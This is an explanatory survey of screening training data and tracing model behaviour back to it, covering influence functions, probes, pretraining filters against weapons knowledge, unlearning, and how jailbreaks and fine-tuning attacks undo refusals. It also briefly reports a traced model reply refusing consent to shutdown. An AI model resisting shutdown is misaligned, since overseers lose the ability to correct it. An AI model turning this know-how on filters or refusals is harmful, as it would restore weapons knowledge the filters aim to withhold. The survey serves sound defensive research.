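# Pre-hoc moderation and post-hoc attribution in the development of language models

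## What screening and tracing each do

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and nearly all of its behaviour comes from the examples and rewards its developers use in training. Some of that behaviour is unsafe. For example, a model may give instructions for making a weapon or develop a habit that nobody intended. Developers use *pre-hoc moderation*, or screening, to check training data or prompts before the model uses them, and to block, remove or rewrite whatever looks unsafe. After a model has misbehaved, they can use *post-hoc attribution*, or tracing, to find the data, reward or training stage that produced the behaviour.

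To screen training data, a developer has to know beforehand what the harm looks like, at least well enough to train or instruct a system to recognise it. Screening then gives a decision on whether to keep each text. Tracing can begin without a description of the harm, but the developer needs an instance of it, the training data and usually access to the model's internals. It produces a list of training examples, ranked by how strongly each is suspected of causing the behaviour. It is often hard to establish whether the top-ranked examples did cause it.

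### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, each with different material. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo models are a convenient example because the institute publishes all of their training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and similar text. Midtraining continues in the same way on 100 billion tokens that the developers picked to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. A short extra stage trains the model to handle long documents.

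Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies prompts and the answers the model should give. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked accepted and the other rejected. The Olmo developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on such pairs directly. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, or *rollouts*, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

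| Stage | What the model receives | What a developer can screen |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining | Documents | Whole documents, or passages within them |
| SFT | Prompts with answers | The prompts, the answers, or both |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers | The pairs, and the label that marks one as accepted |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts, and scores for rollouts | The prompts, the rollouts and the scoring rule |
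| After release | Users' prompts | Each prompt on its way in, each answer on its way out |

The training stages use very different amounts of data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) counts 3.2 billion documents in the training data of OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an earlier model in the family. Post-training supplied only 1.7 million of them, about 0.035% of the tokens, although these examples teach the model how to answer people. A small team could read a fair sample of the post-training data, but the rest is too large for anyone to read.

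Screening at the SFT stage can be simple. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that, while preparing OLMo 2, the developers noticed some models inventing a knowledge cutoff date and opening answers with a stock phrase about being an AI language model. These faults were associated with instructions that mentioned a date cutoff, so the developers filtered those instructions out for two of the model sizes. They had to notice the faults before they could write the filter, and much screening probably begins with this kind of informal tracing.

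### Thresholds and base rates

Screening nearly always comes down to one rule. Compute a score $s(x)$ for the text $x$, and flag the text if

$$s(x) > t,$$

where $t$ is a threshold that the developer picks. The score can come from a *moderation classifier*, a model whose job is to rate how harmful a text is, or from an *LLM judge*, a general language model with instructions to read the text and grade it.

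*Recall* is the share of harmful texts that the screen flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless texts that the screen flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, because the screen also flags more harmless texts.

A classifier can look excellent on recall and false positives and still have terrible precision. Take one million documents of which 0.1% are harmful, and a screen with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. There are 1,000 harmful documents, and the screen catches 950. There are 999,000 harmless ones, and the screen flags 9,990 of those. Of 10,940 flags, only 8.7% are right. The general formula, with $\pi$ for the share of harmful documents (the *base rate*), $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-positive rate, is

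$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, $f$ has to be tinier still, or the false flags swamp the true ones.

How much false flags matter depends on what happens to a flagged text. In pretraining, the developer can throw away all 10,940 documents and lose about 1.1% of the corpus. That loss matters little if the mistakes fall at random, but it matters more if they are concentrated in one subject, for instance if a screen for biological weapons keeps discarding ordinary virology. On a corpus of 3.2 billion documents, the same rates would flag about 35 million and still leave some 160,000 harmful ones in. After release, false flags affect users, because a screen with the same rates would turn away more than ten innocent requests for each harmful one it stops.

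One remedy is a stricter threshold. Suppose it cuts the false-positive rate to 0.1% and recall to 80%. The screen then produces 800 true flags and 999 false ones, and misses 200 harmful documents, up from 50. Another remedy is to run a slower, more careful check on only the flagged texts. Harmful documents already make up 8.7% of those, so a second screen with the same error rates as the first would leave about 900 true flags and 100 false ones. This assumes that the two screens err independently, which is optimistic because unusual texts will often cause errors in both.

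Adjusting a classifier's threshold does not help it catch harm that its score does not measure. Developers estimate recall on a labelled test set, so a figure of 95% applies only to the kinds of harm somebody thought to label. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* names the reliance on a predefined list of harms as a main weakness of moderation classifiers, along with the computation needed to train them. Tracing has some appeal because it starts from the model's behaviour rather than from a predefined list.

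### Leaving one example out

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) ask how a model's predictions would change if one training example had been missing. Most tracing methods try to answer this question. The most direct way to answer it is *leave-one-out* retraining, which involves removing the example, training again from the start, and comparing the two models.

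Retraining a large language model once for each document is infeasible. Ettinger and colleagues report that training and evaluating Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. At that price, one run for each of OLMo 2's 3.2 billion documents would cost nearly $9 quadrillion.

Measuring one example's effect by retraining takes a surprising amount of computation even on toy models, because training is noisy. Two runs on identical data give slightly different models if they start from different random numbers, and the effect of one example can easily be smaller than that difference. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on faster attribution methods, includes a true leave-one-out test on GPT-2 small with a training set of only 1,024 text sequences. The test covered 50 examples. For each of 50 random seeds, it required training one model on the full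 set and 50 models that each left out one example, for 2,550 runs in all.

Leave-one-out also has a conceptual problem when a behaviour has many sources. If fifty documents all give the same bad advice and any one is removed, the model still learns it from the other forty-nine. Leave-one-out therefore assigns each document a contribution of roughly zero, although together they are the whole cause. In such cases, it makes more sense to leave out a group of documents.

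### Influence functions

Koh and Liang used the *influence function*, a method from statistics, to estimate how removing a training example would affect a model. The method uses the trained model to calculate the effect of a tiny change in the example's weight in training, without retraining, and then extrapolates to full removal.

The calculation needs a *loss*, a number that is high when the model gives an answer low probability. It also needs *gradients*. The gradient of the loss on some text is a list with one entry per model parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. To trace a harmful answer, let $z_{\text{test}}$ be the prompt together with that answer, $z$ a training example, $\hat\theta$ the trained parameters and $n$ the number of training examples. Then

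$$\text{effect of removing } z \text{ on } L(z_{\text{test}}) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$ is the direction in which the parameters would move if $z$ were removed from the training data. $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse, which Koh and Liang describe as the "resistance" of the other training examples, determines how far the parameters would move. Multiplying by the test gradient then gives the resulting change in the loss on the harmful answer. A positive result means that removing $z$ would make the harmful answer less likely, so $z$ may have contributed to it.

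Suppose a model has two parameters and 1,000 training examples. The test gradient is (1, 1), and the training loss has curvature 4 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second, so the inverse Hessian multiplies the first entry of a gradient by 0.25 and the second by 2. Training example A has gradient (2, 0) and example B has gradient (0, 1). A plain product of gradients gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, so A appears to contribute more to the harmful answer. With the inverse Hessian included, A scores 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and B scores 2 × 1 = 2. B now ranks higher because the other examples constrain the second parameter much less than the first, so B could change the model more. Dividing B's score by $n$ gives the prediction that removing B raises the loss on the harmful answer by 0.002, which makes that answer about 0.2% less likely. An example with gradient (0, −1) would score −2,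 meaning that removing it would make the harmful answer slightly more likely.

The influence formula is an extrapolation, and a model with one parameter shows how far off it can be. If the model is the average of 1, 2, 3 and 10, its value is 4. (This counts as training because the average minimises the squared error.) Removing the 10 lowers the average to 2, but the influence formula predicts 2.5. With a thousand numbers instead of four, the predicted change would be off by only one part in a thousand.

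Koh and Liang checked the method against retraining on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For one misclassified image, they took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence and retrained the classifier with each one removed in turn. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones.

Language models are a much harder case. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) examined models with up to 52 billion parameters. The full Hessian for the largest would have nearly 3 × 10²¹ entries, so the paper used *EK-FAC*, which approximates the Hessian by treating each layer as independent of the others and building each layer's part from two far smaller matrices.

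The researchers note that the classical derivation assumes training has reached a single best set of parameters, whereas real networks have many equally good sets and developers stop training early. In that situation, the formula estimates the change in a model that stays close to its present parameters, which may differ from the change produced by training again from scratch. The work also covers only pretrained models, before any post-training, and searches only a fraction of the pretraining text. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) also uses only a sample, of 5 million documents, because scoring the whole corpus was infeasible. An influence ranking at this scale can show the strongest influences among the documents searched, but there may be stronger ones among the documents that were not scored.

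### Activations, probes and disagreement between methods

Gradients take a lot of compute, so many methods instead use *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. A text's activations at a given layer form a list, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If texts with some property, such as unsafe advice, tend to lie on one side of that space, a developer can find a direction, called a *probe*, that separates them from other texts. Scoring a new text then takes one multiplication of its activations with the probe.

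A probe can be used for screening by setting a threshold on its score, and for tracing by ranking the training data by that score after something has gone wrong, which takes little compute. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) attributes behaviour to directions like a probe's instead of to single test examples. Simple probe scores roughly approximate the full influence calculation, and the paper reports that they give comparable results more than ten times faster.

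*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares twelve attribution methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. The methods fall into families that use gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or word overlap. Scores agree moderately well within a family, but agreement across families is low and varies with the task. Two developers using different methods could therefore trace the same behaviour in the same training set and identify rather different examples as likely sources, and the scores alone would not show who was right.

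### Causing, supporting and resembling

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "attribution", which covers two relations. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates them. A source is *corroborative* if its content supports the output, as a citation does, and *contributive* if it was in the training data and the model would have behaved differently without it.

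In their running example, someone asks a model for the diameter of the moon, and it answers "3,475 kilometers". An astronomy page with that figure corroborates the answer from any model, whether or not the model was trained on the page. Showing that a training document contributed requires a comparison with a model trained without it. The result also depends on the measure. If the new model answers "3,475,000 meters", the loss on the original wording may have changed a lot, but the claim is the same, so the document made no difference on a measure that compares meanings. If the new model can answer only "At least 3,000 kilometers", the document did contribute.

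A training text may also resemble an output without having influenced it. The OLMoTrace system of Liu and colleagues takes an answer from an OLMo model and finds, in about four and a half seconds, passages in the training data that contain parts of the answer word for word. It is useful for looking up these passages, but its developers warn that a match is neither evidence that the passage had a causal effect on the answer nor a citation that supports it.

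Measurements also show a difference between passages that support an answer and passages that cause it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced factual answers with two kinds of method. Ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact, while their gradient method was better at finding passages that move the model towards the answer. They measured this influence by training the model for one extra step on a passage and checking how much the probability of the answer rose. Many of the influential passages never stated the fact and only reinforced certain names or kinds of answer. The gap between support and influence narrowed as models grew.

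Grosse and colleagues found something similar for behaviour when they looked for the pretraining texts that most influenced an assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. In an 810-million-parameter model, the top texts shared little with the reply beyond words such as "continue" and "existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. A keyword screen would not stop that scene, and it is hard to see what a developer would gain by deleting it.

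Gradient methods can also become less accurate when many documents state the same fact or when unrelated documents resemble the test question. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned models on invented facts so that they knew which documents had taught each one. With one document per fact, the gradient method TRAK ranked the true source first about 90% of the time. With fifty documents per fact, it recovered fewer than a tenth of them, and EK-FAC's score dropped from 0.70 to 0.45. TRAK's score fell almost to zero when they added documents that copied the form of the test question but were unrelated to its content. The evidence in a document tends to be in a few tokens, but the standard methods average over all the tokens. Keeping only the top-scoring tokens and using a different loss for the gradients raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage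 points. Keyword search did well throughout, but the invented facts contained distinctive words to search for, and a general readiness to go along with harmful requests has no such words.

### The retraining test

Because the scores are estimates and the methods disagree, a claim about cause needs an experiment. In a *retraining test*, the developer removes or changes the suspected data, trains again, and measures whether the behaviour falls more than it does after removing the same amount of data at random. The random control is needed because removing any few per cent of a training set changes the model somewhat. Repeating the test also helps. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* averages its check over five training runs.

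A positive result shows that the set as a whole contributed, but not that every example in it did. A negative result is harder to interpret. The method may have picked the wrong examples, or it may have picked the right ones but left enough similar data to produce the same behaviour. The behaviour may also come from an earlier stage of training, in which case no change to the later data could remove it.

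The time and compute needed for a retraining test depend on the stage. Repeating pretraining is impractical for most purposes, so researchers use substitutes like the single extra training step of Chang and colleagues. Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days for Olmo 3 Think 32B, and those 9 days included several attempts at each stage. It is realistic to ask for a retraining test of fine-tuning data on models of modest size.

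### Prevention, diagnosis and repair

A developer whose model is, or may be, unsafe has three separate tasks. *Prevention* means that the unsafe behaviour never arises or never reaches a user. To show that a screen achieves this, the developer compares how often the behaviour occurs with and without the screen, and weighs the difference against what the screen wrongly removed. *Diagnosis* means identifying the data, reward or training stage responsible, and the standard of proof is the retraining test. *Repair* means changing the model so that the behaviour occurs less often and other abilities do not suffer.

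Screening is well suited to prevention and tracing to diagnosis, but neither is well suited to repair. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that finding the bad data does not settle how to fix the model, because removing an example, changing its weight and replacing it are different interventions, and an estimate for one does not carry over to another. They cite an experiment by Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to trace toxic language in a small model back to its pretraining documents. Dropping the top 10% of documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of them cut it by a third, but made the model 21% worse on a standard measure of language prediction. Suppressing the toxic tokens inside the documents reduced toxicity by a factor of four to ten.

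In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a comparable gap in fine-tuning data. They used influence scores to select 2.5% of the SFT examples for four open models, then retrained each model from the same starting point with the data in the same order, using random selections as controls. The target behaviour was declining to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in those examples shifted the behaviour strongly in both directions, and by more than rewriting random examples did. The scores could therefore be used to find examples that would change the model's behaviour when modified, but deleting those examples was a poor way to change it.

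The pattern also held for refusing harmful requests. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 0.79 for safety on one set of harmful prompts. Deleting examples from either end of the influence ranking barely changed the score, to 0.78, while rewriting the answers in examples that the influence scores marked as helpful raised it to 0.88. Rewriting also made the model refuse far more harmless requests, and its score on XSTest, a benchmark for that fault, fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

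## Removing weapons knowledge from pretraining text

A language model picks up most of its factual knowledge in pretraining. Later safety training mostly changes which requests the model refuses, so the knowledge is still available to anyone who gets past the refusals. A user can try to bypass them with a specially written prompt, called a *jailbreak*. If the model is *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download its parameters, an attacker can also train the refusals away. Removing weapons knowledge from the pretraining text should in principle defeat both attacks, because the model never learns the material. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested this by pretraining models from scratch with and without the suspect text.

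### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a test of this filtering in August 2025. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored every document in a pretraining set for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They removed the documents that scored above a threshold, then trained one model on the rest and another on unfiltered text. They used the same number of documents for both models, so a smaller amount of training data could not explain a worse result from the filtered one.

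The researchers tried five ways of scoring documents. The one that took the least compute searched for names from a list of dangerous agents and materials. Another used a simple classifier based only on words and pairs of adjacent words. A third compared the predictions of two language models. The researchers reasoned that a document probably contains weapons text if a model specialised in such text predicts it much better than an ordinary model does. They also gave an LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a written definition of harmful content and asked it to flag documents that met it. Finally, they fine-tuned a much smaller model on labelled examples.

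They had no labelled documents for comparing these classifiers, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. A version of the same model without the usual refusals wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. The researchers then computed each classifier's *F1 score*, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number:

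$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers scanned it with the small model. They also tried the prompted classifier as a second step.

The F1 scores suggested that this second check would help, but it made the filter worse. With the second check, filtering did not lower the trained model's score on weapons questions. The score rose slightly, though this may be noise. If the second check reviewed only documents the first had flagged, it could only put documents back into the corpus, and it must have put back many that helped the model answer weapons questions.

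Chen and colleagues suspect that real pretraining documents were too different from the synthetic ones. This is plausible, since an answer to an exam question is short and stays on its subject, whereas a web page can have one dangerous paragraph in an otherwise ordinary article. They also suggest that harm is hard to define in a prompt, and that the fine-tuned model learned distinctions from its examples that the written definition missed. They did not test either explanation. The F1 scores were a poor guide to which filter would work, and the researchers discovered this only by pretraining models.

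They chose the fine-tuned classifier alone, and their headline result is a 33% reduction in harmful capability. WMDP questions have four options, so guessing gives a score of 25%. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%, each give or take 0.4 points. Measured from the chance level, the reduction is

$$1-\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25} \;=\; 1-\frac{5.8}{8.7} \;\approx\; 0.33.$$

The absolute drop is only 2.9 points. If the margins of 0.4 are independent standard errors, the reduction is 33%, give or take about 6 percentage points. If a model guesses whenever it can't answer a question, a score of 33.7% means that it can answer about 12 questions in 100 without guessing, and 30.8% means about 8. The experiment therefore reduced weapons knowledge somewhat in a model that had very little to begin with.

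The researchers found that filtering at the chosen threshold did not significantly reduce performance on general knowledge, harmless chemistry and biology, code or prose. Results in mathematics were noisier, with some thresholds helping and others hurting. The researchers also read a sample of the flagged documents and found the kind of information they wanted to remove. This checks the filter's precision, but not how much harmful text it missed.

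### Deep Ignorance

In the same month, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reported a much larger effect. Researchers from the research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted to remove knowledge of *dual-use* biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications, as a stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons.

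The filtering pipeline has two stages. First, a program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on dual-use biology. More than 90% of the documents searched contain fewer than two of the terms and go straight into the training set. A small classifier then determines which of the remaining documents to remove. Because so few documents reach the classifier, running it took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the model.

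The strongest filter in the study skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist caught, about 8.4% of the main pretraining set and 9.4% of the smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. A weaker version added the classifier for that final set only and removed 5.0% of it. The classifier therefore cleared almost half of what the blocklist had caught there. If the classifier was right, the strongest filter removed a lot of harmless biology text. The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and topped up the filtered sets to keep the amount of training the same.

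Filtering does not seem to have reduced the models' general ability. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on MMLU questions outside biology and on tests of physical common sense, reading and everyday reasoning. However, the models were fairly weak for their size. The team trained them only until the unfiltered model passed 50% on the biology part of WMDP, and did not turn them into chat assistants.

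O'Brien and colleagues also found that always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46% on WMDP's biology questions, without any knowledge of biology. They therefore dropped questions that other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a second test of 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options side by side and the researchers compare how probable it makes each answer. On this test, the filtered models scored at chance. Some of the 8.7-point margin over guessing that Anthropic reported for its unfiltered model may also have come from such shortcuts, which no filter could remove, so the loss of real knowledge may have been larger than 33%.

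The main experiment simulated an attacker who downloads the model and trains it on the missing subject. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the dual-use biology documents for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. They compared the filtered models with models protected by *circuit breaking*, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning. Circuit breaking also failed quickly when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models learned nothing about the subject from that text.

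The 300-million-token attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost under $70 at $2 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run many thousands. They think collecting good training data would be harder, since WMDP's documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. This argument is reasonable for secret or scattered knowledge, but much less so for a subject anyone can look up in published papers.

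A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking was much better at preventing this, because it interferes with how a model processes the subject as well as with recall. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection across the team's attacks, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning together with a prompt that supplied the relevant information.

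A model trained without weapons knowledge may still be able to use papers it is given, and how much this matters depends on who is using the model. A person who can find the right paper may not need much help from the model, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, although a model that can search the web and follow what it reads may still save that person a lot of work. The same ability could be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers, because the company could give vetted scientists access to a database of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else.

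### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Filtering whole documents is imprecise. If an article about growing vegetables indoors mentions salmonella in one sentence, a document filter must either remove the whole article or keep that sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, while preserving biology, the field closest to medicine. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

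To filter tokens, the researchers first had to label them. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. Language models described each feature and picked out those related to medicine, which left about 600. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features at four standard deviations above their average. The researchers then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature at all. In a phrase such as "insert the catheter", this labels the whole instruction rather than only the technical word.

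Labelling an entire corpus this way would be far too slow, so Rathi and Radford labelled a sample and used it to train a probe on a small language model that reads text in both directions. The probe reached an F1 score of 0.89. They then filtered in two ways. In *loss masking*, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. *Removal* also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

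Token filtering beat document filtering at every threshold tested. For the same loss of medical ability, it reduced biology ability less, because a token filter can remove the same medical content while discarding less of everything else. This was true even though the document classifier had the higher F1 score, 0.94. The two scores are for different tasks, and a document classifier can classify every document correctly and still discard much harmless text within the documents it removes.

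To calculate the compute slowdown from filtering, they take the filtered model's loss on medical text and estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering.

The 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending the trend below the measured range. Training data for these models grows in proportion to parameters, so compute grows with the square of model size. A 7,000-fold reduction in compute therefore means a model about 84 times smaller, with roughly 21 million parameters, but the smallest model in the series had 61 million. A 30-fold reduction corresponds to about 330 million parameters, well inside the range. The slowdown also measures how much the model failed to learn in pretraining, not how hard it would be to teach it the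 subject afterwards.

Other tests support this finding. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, but did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology and no worse in other sciences. When asked common health questions, the token-filtered models often gave circular answers or fluent but false ones, and an LLM judge rated their answers about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Open questions are useful evidence because a model cannot answer them by comparing options.

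Rathi and Radford gave filtered and unfiltered models the same refusal training. Models filtered by token removal then refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary requests. They suspect that a model can recognise medical questions without knowing medicine, because it only has to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. Document filtering worked badly here, as those models refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

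Token filtering can still work with inaccurate labels if the filter removes more text. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold so that the filter removed nearly everything medical, along with a lot that was not, recovered much of the benefit in larger models. These models could learn the other subjects from the remaining text, although their performance on those subjects still suffered somewhat. Token classifiers also worked nearly as well when the training labels applied to whole sentences or documents, which are much easier to obtain.

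Missing labels are more serious. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with labels on only half of the data and had the filter treat the rest as safe. On the subjects the filter was supposed to remove, the filtered model did as well as an unfiltered model would after 85% of its training. The restricted documents the filter missed were enough to teach the model most of the restricted knowledge. This agrees with Rathi and Radford's advice to favour recall over precision.

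### Rewriting instead of deleting

Luo and colleagues found that rewriting examples in fine-tuning data changed a model's behaviour far more than deleting them did. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to pretraining. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 with a language model and a smaller classifier, and kept the higher score. A language model then rewrote harmful pages as conversations, lectures and other educational formats, producing about 100 billion tokens. For example, a filter would have removed a web page about a postcard of a lynching in Minnesota, including the history it contained. The model instead rewrote the page as a conversation in which a parent explains the picture and the racism behind it to a child.

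The team also turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why. They tagged other harmful passages so that a search procedure can steer the finished model away from continuations likely to lead to the tag. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the methods together reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%. Scores on standard benchmarks held up, but the model refused somewhat more harmless requests. These results don't isolate the effect of rewriting.

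O'Brien and colleagues later attacked models from this project and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that the kind of harm explains the difference. Making a toxic remark or going along with a bad request takes no special knowledge, so a model can learn to do it from ordinary text. Facts about a pathogen come from a small number of documents, and a model that was not trained on them has little other material to learn those facts from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering is more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrow behaviours.

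Rewriting weapons text has not worked so well. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the dual-use biology papers with false information, once subtly and once blatantly, and mixed the results into the last stage of training. They expected this to protect the model better than filtering alone, but it gave no clear benefit and often raised the model's score on the weapons questions. They suspect that even false biology made the model more familiar with the subject and so better at exploiting shortcuts in the tests. They also doubt that documents falsified one at a time could give a model a consistent set of wrong beliefs. Deletion looks like the better choice for facts like these, though a developer would presumably want the model to understand a history of racial violence.

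### Does prevention beat later removal?

The main alternative to filtering is *unlearning*, which trains a finished model to forget a subject. A common method, RMU, pushes the model's activations on the unwanted subject towards a random direction and is designed to leave its other activations unchanged. Critics usually say that unlearning hides knowledge instead of removing it, so a little fine-tuning brings it back.

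Like the comparison with circuit breaking, the experiments mostly support this criticism, but the advantage of filtering varies widely. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo token removal as to undo RMU, but only 1.5 times as many to undo document filtering. Roland and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about half a million tokens mostly reversed another unlearning method, while filtered models were much more resistant.

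Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, report a less favorable result for document filters. They also used medicine as the unwanted subject, and removed the fifth of their pretraining text with the most medical content. They then applied RMU, an unlearning method, to the filtered model, so their comparison shows what unlearning adds to filtering. For each model, they measured how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would need to train it on before it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model.

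| Protection | Tokens needed, 113M-parameter model | Tokens needed, 1.03B-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

The 100,000 tokens for the larger model are about the length of a novel and about 0.0005% of its pretraining data. This seems hard to reconcile with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Part of the difference probably comes from measuring how well the models predict text. The models were trained on web pages, and a little fine-tuning can teach them the style of medical papers, which improves their predictions without teaching them much medicine. Roland and colleagues avoided this problem by including other scientific papers in every model's training text. Glarou and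 Jaggi's attacked models also stayed worse than the unfiltered one at some medical questions for longer than the table implies, but the result is still a reason not to treat resistance to one attack as a general property of filtering.

The last row of the table describes Glarou and Jaggi's own method. Every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they take one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. In the larger model, the attack then took 20 times as much effort as it did with filtering alone, and there was hardly any effect on general text. Much of the advantage of prevention may therefore come from intervening during pretraining, and leaving the text out may be one of the weaker ways to do so. But when they continued the attack for longer, the models trained with this method and the token-filtered models ended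 up about equally good at medical questions.

### Larger models

Two of the 2026 studies found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grows with model size. Rathi and Radford saw this in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues in models of up to 5 billion, although they trained only one model of each kind at the largest sizes. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can get from any text, while larger models gain more from specialised documents and are therefore more affected when a filter removes them.

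The evidence from a much larger commercial model is less encouraging. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examined gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. OpenAI had filtered the model's pretraining text for hazardous biology and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction, after training both to stop refusing. The two did about equally well on biology tests. However, halving the data on a subject is very different from removing it, since a model can learn a fact from half the documents that state it. The two models were also separate products and may have differed in other ways.

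The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (October 2026) reported that filtering was effective and selective in models that work with protein sequences instead of language, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. The underlying paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), used only one type of model and notes that most of the relevant data is public, so an attacker in this field may have no trouble finding what the filter removed. O'Brien, who led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, has since warned that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models and that aggressive filtering will not remain effective as models improve.

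### Dual-use science and harms nobody has named

Medicine and weapons often draw on the same knowledge, so an effective filter can make a model worse at legitimate science. Glarou and Jaggi's results give some idea of how much worse. In their largest model, document filtering aimed at medicine raised the loss on correct answers by 1.27 for medical questions and by 0.44 for biology questions, compared with 0.03 for general ones. A narrower filter would remove less biology, but in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from the published work that filtering has been durable for whole fields of science but not for niche topics. They leave open whether it can work where harmful and beneficial skills are intertwined, as in attacking and defending computer systems.

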